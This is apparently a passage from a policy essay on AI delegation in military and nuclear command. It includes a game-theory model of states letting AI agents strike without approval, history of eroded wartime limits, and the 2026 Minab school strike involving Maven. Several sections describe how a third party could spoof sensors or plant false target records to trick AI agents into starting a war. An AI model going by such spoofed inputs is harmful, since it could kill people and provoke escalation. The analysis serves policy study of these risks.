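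Some commanders favored firing on warning of an attack. A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that this was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes to retaliate, but argued that policy should not force a president to do so.

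Most of this pressure comes from missiles in silos, which cannot be moved to safety but can be launched quickly when American sensors detect an incoming attack. Bombers can take off if there is enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Chambers and colleagues expect little pressure to launch if an attack threatens only a few silos, because hundreds of other land-based missiles would remain. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning.

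Their study also considers something close to a catalytic plot, in which a third party hacks the American warning system and inserts false information. They think a massive American launch in response to a nonexistent attack is extremely improbable, partly because officers caught every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. Officers would also ask whether an attack made sense in the current international situation.

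These are good reasons to expect the system to catch an accidental false alarm. They are less reassuring about a plot, because a plotter could wait for a crisis in which an attack seemed plausible. Chambers and colleagues themselves think mistakes are more likely during a conflict, when leaders have little time to work out what the other side intends.

### Forces that can wait

A state that expects enough of its forces to survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. During the false alarm of October 1962, the absence of an explosion showed that there was no attack.

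For retaliation, the deadline in the time budget is the moment when the state can no longer strike back, which may be long after the first impact. Suppose a state is confident that its submarines could still receive orders three days (4,320 minutes) after an attack. Brown and Lewis put the launch process for American submarine missiles at 12 minutes. With 16 minutes for detection and assessment, the leader would have 4,320 − 16 − 12 = 4,292 minutes to decide, or almost three days. Submarine missiles take longer to launch than those in silos, but the difference is tiny compared with three days.

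Brown and Lewis want the president to tell the military to plan and practise on the assumption that retaliation would take place over days. They prefer this to physical measures such as storing warheads away from missiles, because changing the plans would not create a race to rearm in a crisis. If warheads were stored separately, both sides might rush to put them back, and each might be tempted to attack before the other had finished.

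Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option to launch quickly. They argue that Russia would be less confident about trying to destroy American missiles on the ground if the president could fire them within minutes. They recommend making nuclear forces and communications harder to destroy and preparing the president's advisers better. The two proposals are largely compatible, because a state can keep the ability to launch quickly while making sure it rarely has a reason to use it. Both depend on communications, since a submarine that survives but cannot receive an order gives the president no extra time.

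AI could also leave less time for a human decision. John Shanahan warns in an article for the Arms Control Association that a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival's AI could reliably find its submarines or mobile launchers. In a crisis, that state might then want to fire before it lost them.

### Why two states might both delegate

States may let AI agents strike without approval even when a human has time to decide, because each state fears that its rival will act faster. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could leave both states worse off.

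Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to delegate strike authority to an AI agent. A state that delegates gains a speed advantage, *b*, worth 3, and its rival loses 3. Each state that delegates also adds 2 to both sides' expected losses, because its agent might start a war by mistake or be tricked into one. That added loss could represent a 1% chance of a war in which each side loses 200.

If only A delegates, it gets 3 − 2 = 1, while B gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out, but either agent can start a false war, so each state gets 3 − 3 − 2 − 2 = −4. The table lists A's result first.

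| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets −4 by delegating and −5 by keeping approval. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both delegate and get −4, although both could have had 0 by keeping human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

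If the advantage is worth only 1, neither state delegates, so the dilemma disappears. A state that delegates alone gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both keep human approval. If its rival has already delegated, it gets −4 by delegating too and −3 by keeping human approval.

More generally, let *L* be the false-war loss that each delegating state adds to both sides. Delegating changes a state's result by *b* − *L* whatever the rival does, so the state delegates if *b* > *L*. If both delegate, each gets −2*L*, so they face the dilemma whenever *b* > *L* > 0. If the rival's loss from the speed advantage is *d* instead of *b*, the condition becomes *L* < *b* < *d* + 2*L*.

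The dilemma arises because each state ignores the harm it does to the other. One way out is to make speed less valuable. If a state's forces can survive an attack, its rival gains less by striking quickly, which might reduce *b* from 3 to 1. Another is to make sure leaders do not underestimate *L*. Suppose the 1% chance of a false war includes only accidents, and deliberate plots add another 1%. *L* is then 4 instead of 2, and an advantage of 3 is no longer worth the risk. A government that overlooks such plots could delegate against its own interests.

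Making agents safer can leave both states worse off, because they may then trust the agents enough to use them. If *L* is 4 and *b* is 3, neither state delegates and both get 0. If engineers then halve the risk, *L* falls to 2, both states delegate, and both get −4. Further improvements would reduce the harm, but both states would still be better off without delegation as long as *L* was above zero.

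### What the model leaves out

The model treats delegation as a single choice made once. Real rivals deal with each other for decades, so one might keep human approval for as long as the other does. Each would need to know whether the other still required approval, and the model does not cover how they could find out. States can also delegate some acts and require human approval for others. Giving an agent authority to intercept missiles may bring a large benefit and little risk of war, while giving it authority to hit foreign radars may bring little benefit and a large risk.

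The false-war loss may also change with experience. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) expected AI in nuclear command to be most destabilizing at first, while expertise is low, and less so once people understand how to use it. This is plausible for ordinary errors, which operators can study and correct, but less certain for deception, because plotters also learn from experience.

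The model also adds the two states' risks together, but two fast agents could make each other more dangerous. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. If two delegating states each faced an extra loss of 2 from this kind of interaction, both would get −6 instead of −4. A state whose rival had delegated would then do better to keep human approval, which would give it −5.

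The prisoner's dilemma would have become a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state would want to delegate first and make sure its rival knew, so that the rival would back down.

### Automated nuclear threats

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) examine this kind of contest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, which may be the strongest case that a state could benefit from automating nuclear weapons. They consider a government that invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war if anyone intervenes. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Schwartz and Horowitz are warning that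 an aggressor might find this tempting, not recommending it.

The evidence in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) comes from three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

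In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version also that the system is on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, who each read about either an automated or a human-controlled threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more reluctant to defy Putin, with 20% strongly opposing the use of missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using force.

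People who read about the automated system in this experiment were told that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. That sentence may have exaggerated the contrast between the two versions, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed it and its counterpart in the other version for a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, in February 2024. People still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

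In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament each saw both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the non-automated one. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in fifty. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

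This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, or may have expected to find it easier to explain backing down to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. Seeing both versions may also have encouraged the politicians to treat them differently.

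The experiments show that automation might make some people more willing to back down from a hypothetical threat, but not that a government would do so in a real crisis. A government might doubt that Putin had given up control, and the intelligence agencies in the scenario remove much of that doubt.

Automation could also help a defender. If a surprise attack might kill a country's leaders, a system that guarantees retaliation could deter the attack. It could also give the leaders more time to decide, because the system would retaliate even if they were killed. Depp and Scharre describe this as the purpose of the Soviet system Perimeter.

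Either kind of system would be very useful to someone plotting a catalytic war. In the Estonian scenario, a third party would only have to make Russian sensors report a NATO missile launch, and Russia would fire a nuclear weapon. Nobody can stop the launch, which makes the threat more believable but also makes a forgery more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a hacker might use an automated system to start a nuclear war between two enemies. Their experiments measure part of what an aggressor might gain, but cannot measure this risk, which the aggressor would also face.

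Public participants in the first experiment put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons by mistake more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated. The politicians' estimates did not differ significantly. If governments share the politicians' confidence, they may underestimate *L*.

Even people who want more military AI tend to oppose automated launch. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) supports using AI to understand how conflicts escalate but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds the technical objections that opponents might manipulate the system's inputs and that there is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

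### The view of Scharre and Depp

In January 2024, Depp and Scharre accepted that AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning and helping a state's forces survive an attack. But they wanted the United States to rule out any standing order that would let an algorithm launch nuclear weapons. They argued that a state worried about faster missiles should instead strengthen its retaliatory forces. In the model, stronger retaliatory forces reduce *b*, whereas an automated launch system adds to *L*.

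They also asked whether the military should guard against spoofing by running two AI systems, trained on different data and using different algorithms. This check would take little time, since both systems could run at once. As with two officers, though, it would add little if both systems relied on the same corrupted satellite feed.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They saw modest progress towards human control of nuclear weapons, and called China's 2024 agreement with the United States a valuable first step.

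Their account suggests that the incentive Schwartz and Horowitz describe has not yet led the United States to automate nuclear launches. It is less reassuring about Russia, the country in the experiments, because the Pentagon's priorities are weak evidence of Moscow's. It is also less reassuring about conventional war, because the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in planning and operations. An agent with authority to strike there could start a conflict long before anyone had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

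## What happened to earlier limits in wartime

A promise that a person will decide before a machine strikes is easy to make in peacetime, but it matters only if officers still keep it when they are losing, in a hurry or out of radio contact. Several earlier limits on weapons came under that kind of pressure. Navies abandoned the rules that protected merchant ships, and American and Soviet leaders loosened central control of nuclear weapons even in peacetime. But armies almost never used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe during the Second World War, although both sides had prepared to use it.

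### The submarine rules

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of everyone aboard. They accepted this rule as international law at the London Naval Conference of 1930, and Britain and Germany were among those that reaffirmed it in 1936. Obeying it could be dangerous, because a submarine that surfaced to search a ship lost its concealment and might meet an enemy aircraft.

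The United States dropped the rule on its first day at war. The change came less than five hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, according to Texas A&M University Press (2009), which published Joel Holwitt's history of the decision. The Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare", which let submarines sink Japanese merchant ships without warning. Holwitt, a US Navy submarine officer, argues that this was illegal.

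Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, had promised to lift the rule ten days before the attack, so shock does not explain the decision. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, recounts that on 27 November Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that he would authorize unrestricted warfare as soon as war began. StrategyPage's *Book Review* also finds Holwitt's argument convincing that Pearl Harbor was not the only cause. Holwitt believes that Hart gave the order more than three hours before Stark did. HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and the fleet's war diary and concluded that Hart had waited for Washington, which would mean the rule ended on an order from the top.

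Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, notes that the London treaty had conditioned the submarine captains to spare merchant ships, and that many expected to be personally liable if they attacked one without warning.

Their new orders made military sense. Japan depended on ships to import oil and supply its armies, and American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. Japan could not do comparable damage because the United States relied much less on imports by sea.

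No one punished the Americans afterwards either. When the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, Admiral Chester Nimitz told the tribunal that the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war (Starrett, *Whatever Sinks Your Boat*). The judges found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because of British and American practice.

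### Why gas stayed off the battlefield

A limit can also end through an accident, which is closer to what a deceived AI agent would cause. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) asks why some accidents in that war ended a restraint while governments dismissed others. His proposed explanation is military culture, a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. If a forbidden weapon fits those beliefs, officers will have trained to use it and will treat an enemy's accident as deliberate; otherwise, they will play the incident down.

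Germany's submarine force had the first kind of culture. Hitler wanted his submarines to follow the London rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 nevertheless sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain said the ship had been zigzagging without lights, but it had its lights on and was not zigzagging, and the evening was clear. Legro blames the captain's training, which stressed aggression and never missing an opportunity. Captains did not receive instructions on how to follow the rules until the eve of war.

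Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, which German submariners cited when they asked for the restrictions on them to be lifted. By October, Germany was largely ignoring the rules in its attacks on British shipping. In December, the British submarine *Salmon* had an easy shot at the German liner *Bremen*, but surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft chased the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could have sunk it legally.

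Both countries had also agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. In May 1940, British bombers hit the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly without authorization. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own, and Germany did not retaliate. On 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. The Royal Air Force had taught for two decades that bombing an enemy's morale could win a war, while Germany had built its air force mainly to support the army.

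Gas is Legro's contrasting case. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its first use, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect the ban when war broke out. In 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German military correctly assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The raid and the escaping gas killed soldiers and about 1,000 civilians. The Allies censored the news, and when secrecy became impossible they prepared a statement that they still would not use gas first.

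Neither the German nor the British army liked gas. It slowed the fast advances that German doctrine called for, and its equipment would have clogged supply lines. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it. In 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas. They advised against it, and the air force did not want to give up bomber space for a weapon it trusted less than explosives.

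Legro's theory helps explain why both sides held back from using gas but bombed each other's cities. Fear of retaliation alone cannot explain the difference, because both sides could retaliate in kind against either form of attack. Still, that fear probably mattered more than his account suggests. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps but held back from using it on the battlefield. Desperation might also have led militaries to use gas despite their culture, since Britain planned to use it against German troops if they landed in 1940.

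The American submarine decision is harder for the theory to explain. Legro himself says that the US Navy paid little attention to submarines between the wars, yet it abandoned the London rules even faster than Germany did. The case shows that a plan made at the top can override habits further down, but it does not refute Legro, because his article is about accidents and this was a deliberate choice.

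The London raid resembles what might follow if a third party tricked an AI agent into a small strike. The raid's four deaths did not force Britain to bomb Berlin, which Churchill had already shown interest in doing in July. Legro's cases suggest that the victim's chance of retaliating (*r* in the earlier formula for the chance of war) depends partly on what its armed forces already wanted to do. A plotter would therefore look for a rival whose officers had trained for years to answer a cyberattack quickly and forcefully.

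### Central control of nuclear weapons

By 1948, American policy was that only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons. Fear that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut his lines to the armed forces undermined this rule. In 1957, President Eisenhower approved delegating the authority in advance (predelegation), and by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had instructions that let them use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Eisenhower was nervous about putting any of this in writing.

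In January 1961, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that under the instructions a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the White House might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force. The government released the documents only decades later, so in the meantime most Americans believed that only the president could order a nuclear attack.

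No commander ever used this authority, so loosening the rule did not lead to war. But a plotter who knew of the instructions would have needed only to fake or cause an attack and a loss of contact with Washington.

The Soviet Union had the same fear and built Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. In the best-known account, which comes from people who worked on Soviet command systems, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

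If that account is right, Perimeter barely kept a human in the loop. The officers could have refused, but they would have had very little information to go on. They would have been relatively junior, cut off from everyone who outranked them, and dependent on the readings of the same system that had just given them the decision.

It is unclear how Russia would divide such a decision between people and software today. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) finds an apparent consensus among Russian officials and officers that humans should keep full control of nuclear use, and a debate about automating parts of early warning and NC3. Experts at a defence ministry research centre wrote in 2021 that AI should help analyse the situation and officials should make the final decision. The paper relies on doctrine and public statements, which are weak evidence of what Russia has installed.

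### Patriots in Iraq and drones in Ukraine

Machines can also take over a decision when people have no time to make it or lose contact with the weapon. The Patriot air-defence system can fire at incoming missiles automatically or wait for its crew to give the order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews expected ballistic missiles that would leave them very little time to decide.

The battery that shot down a British Tornado that March mistook the jet for a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The US Army responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby so the system could not fire by itself.

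That precaution lasted little more than a week. On 2 April, a Patriot battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, but there was none. According to Paul Scharre, who has written a history of autonomous weapons, the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Someone had given an order just before the launch, but apparently nobody had decided to shoot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

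In Ukraine, jamming has led both sides to adopt software that steers small attack drones at the end of their flight. A pilot normally steers the drone by video until it hits, but a jammer near the target can cut the link during the last few hundred metres. With the software, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it without further instructions.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about 13 drones for ten hits instead of about 67. A commander who is short of drones and pilots would not willingly give up that advantage.

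A person still chooses the target, but once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle. No treaty required the pilot to keep control until impact, so nobody had to ask for a waiver. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot can steer until impact. If asked, engineers can sometimes reduce the pressure to automate while leaving the decision with a person.

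### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the volume of strikes tested human approval. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Maven can cut the time needed to plan a strike from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

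Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude even while the company was in its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it.

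Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

This is a strike rate, and it does not mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, and the average time available for each approval is

time per target = number of approvers × time each one works ÷ number of targets.

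If 50 officers had each worked for 12 hours, they would have had 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Three officers would have had about two minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many officers there were. Much of the work was also done earlier. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which also cites a Washington Post report that they added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Review time could therefore have varied widely, and an officer might have studied one site for a day in 2025 and accepted another from a list in seconds.

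### The school in Minab

One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most reports say at least 120 children died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go up to about 180. Just Security reports that missile fragments matched the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war.

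The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the Minab school strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, but more than 120 days after the strike there was still no final accounting. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story summarized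 in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Newsweek found it still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes from leaks, most of which point to old data. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry blamed an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target records. According to a Los Angeles Times story summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The warnings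 appeared in the software officers used to develop targets.

Sources disagree about how much to blame AI. Semafor's sources blame people. Officials cited in Bloomberg's investigation listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. These accounts are compatible because people decided to trust old records and to shrink the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent such mistakes, while the software let them plan more strikes than they could check properly.

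Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month.

### Approval in form and in substance

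Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Retired general David Petraeus, who was not part of the operation, also believes a human made the final decision. Nothing in the published reporting contradicts them. The school strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped it.

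On the available evidence, people formally approved the strike at Minab, but they seem to have lacked the information that meaningful human control requires. Semafor points out that people with outdated records would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Only the unpublished report could show how long the approvers had, and whether an officer could have delayed a strike on the opening morning of a war without harming their career.

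A similar failure happened in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the maps and databases that American officials used did not show it. An intelligence officer doubted the target but failed to get the strike stopped. Many people in China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. The problem therefore predates AI, though using AI to plan strikes in minutes leaves fewer chances for someone with doubts to speak up.

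The Belgrade case also shows why stale records matter for catalytic war. A third party could insert one false entry into a database of thousands, labelling a building that Chinese or Russian personnel use as an Iranian command post. On a day with 1,000 strikes, the entry might get through approval as the school did. John Shanahan, the retired general, warned in an Arms Control Association article that leaders making a nuclear decision might not know that AI in conventional systems had shaped their view of events. He named Project Maven, the programme behind the system, as an example.

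Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares satellite images could well have detected a new wall and a playground. Such software would help most if it used fresh images instead of the database it was checking.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in Minab. In both wars, a person remained formally responsible but did less of the work that would have revealed a mistake.

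### What separated the limits that held

Four factors help explain the different outcomes: whether the limit was clear, whether the other side could retaliate in kind, how useful the forbidden act was, and who could set the limit aside.

| Limit | Clear line? | Fear of retaliation in kind | Military usefulness | Who could drop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas, Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Strong | Low, in the armies' view | National leaders | Largely held |
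| No bombing of cities, 1939–40 | Blurred, since factories stood among homes | Strong | High, in the British air force's view | National leaders | Failed within a year |
| No sinking merchant ships without warning, United States, 1941 | Yes | Weak | High | Navy leadership | Failed within hours of war |
| Only the president orders nuclear use | Yes | None | High, if an attack might kill the president | The president, in secret | Loosened in peacetime |
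| Pilot steers the drone until impact | Blurred | None | High under jamming | Front-line units | Eroding |

The table has only five rows, and the judgments in it are rough. A clear line was not enough, because the submarine rule was as precise as the ban on gas and still failed. Fear of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities. The best predictor is how useful the forbidden method seemed to the people who would do the fighting. Where they wanted to use it, the limit failed or weakened. This fits Legro's emphasis on military beliefs, although in the American submarine case the planners' beliefs seem to have mattered more than the captains'.

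### Would a ban on autonomous first strikes last?

Two rivals could agree that no AI agent may begin an attack on the other's territory, forces or systems unless a person has approved that attack. This limit would be fairly clear for missiles but less clear for cyber operations, where an agent may start by reading files and end by disabling a server. Ukraine's drones suggest how such a limit could loosen. The person first steers the weapon, then marks the target, then perhaps only chooses the area, and each change looks small to the people making it. All three arrangements would still satisfy the Shenzhen understanding's wording, "a human being involved".

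The threat of retaliation in kind would be a weak deterrent against delegating strikes to AI agents. Retaliating with gas hurts the attacker directly, but a state that responds to a rival's delegation by delegating too also adds to its own risk of a false war, as in the delegation game. The threat could still deter a rival that believed it. To retaliate, however, the state would first have to find out that the rival had delegated, and a missing human approval doesn't leave visible evidence as a gas attack does.

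Usefulness is less of a problem for the ban, because a state that starts a war can usually wait for a person to approve the first strike. Armed forces could still come to believe that they need agents to strike without approval. If exercises regularly begin with agents striking before anyone has approved a target, officers will learn to fight that way, just as U-boat captains learned to attack before they heard about the restrictions. A US Autonomous Warfare Command is planned, so the content of its training matters, and the habit would be easiest to prevent before the command opens.

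The deputy secretary of defense can waive reviews of autonomous weapons, which is not an encouraging model for deciding who could set the ban aside. A stronger ban would let only the head of government grant exceptions, in writing, each covering one named adversary and lasting a few days. It would also forbid exceptions that take effect automatically when war begins, roughly the kind Stark promised Hart. Even this safeguard is limited, because Eisenhower loosened the nuclear rule himself as head of government.

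A ban meant to prevent catalytic war has an advantage over the older limits because it matters mostly before the war starts. The submarine rule restrained American captains until Japan attacked, but it did not last a day of fighting. A ban on autonomous first strikes that lasted equally long would have kept a plotter from using such a strike to start the war. The ban would also need to hold during a crisis and during wars with other countries.

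The nuclear cases are the more worrying precedent because controls weakened in peacetime. Leaders loosened them because they feared that an enemy could prevent them from giving orders. The same fear could lead a government to give its agents standing permission to strike if they lose contact. Backup communications and forces that can survive an attack would reduce that temptation more than firmer wording in the ban would. Even then, the ban would probably last longer for missiles than for cyber operations, where it is less clear what the ban covers, speed matters more, and an official could approve an exception without anyone outside the government knowing.

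## How rivals can check and trust the limit

Requiring an officer to approve every first strike makes a state harder to trick into attacking, even if nobody else knows about the rule. But the rule calms a crisis only if the other side believes in it. If an official can approve a secret exception, a rival has to assume that someone might. A government that thinks its rival's agents can fire by themselves may give its own agents the same freedom, or strike first out of fear. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if competitors' machines proved to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

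### A permission nobody can see

Arms inspectors usually count or measure objects. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount.

Permission to fire has no such physical trace. A missile launcher that waits for an officer can have the same shape, radar and crew as one that fires by itself. The only difference may be a software setting, which the owner can change overnight with an update, so an inspector who has read the code could not be sure that it was still the same the next day. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often overstate the problem of fast-changing technology, because armed forces absorb new tools slowly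 and an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. That is persuasive for new weapons, but removing an approval step from a system already in service takes much less work than adopting a new weapon.

Colin Kahl, in his response to Sisson, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Outsiders struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, since the same tool for breaking into networks may sit on military and civilian computers. They also struggle to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. A rule requiring human authorization adds a third difficulty, because a rival would need to know which AI-enabled systems may act without approval.

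Rivals could check the limit through closer inspection. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, argues that states need more monitoring to detect violations when a weapon is indistinguishable from its civilian counterpart. But Kahl warns that this much openness could expose weaknesses or invite spying, which may deter governments from agreeing at all. Inspection also adds a risk of catalytic war, because a third party that stole an inspector's notes could learn what evidence an agent needs before it recommends a strike, and forge it.

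### What partial measures would show

States can still take smaller steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. States use these to prevent unintended conflict through openness, notification and monitoring, without having to limit any weapon.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | What it still would not know | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel glossaries | What the other side's experts mean by a term | Whether the military uses the term that way | Exist, but unofficial |
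| Exchanged testing procedures | How the other side looks for faults | Whether a particular weapon passed | Proposed for weapons |
| Notice of AI exercises | That a swarm taking off is probably not an attack | Whether the drones need approval to fire | Proposed |
| Approval records | Who approved a strike, and when | Whether that person checked the evidence | Proposed |
| Hardware that reports its own use | What a particular chip has been doing | What other computers were doing | Proposed |

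The American glossary that Brookings (2024) published defines meaningful human control, although US policy avoids the phrase. Under this definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to be sure their action is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must have trained on it. These requirements would not be enough to stop a catalytic plot, because an officer could know that a radar is a lawful target without knowing that the evidence against it is forged. Any definition the two governments share should also require the officer to check whether the reported attack is real.

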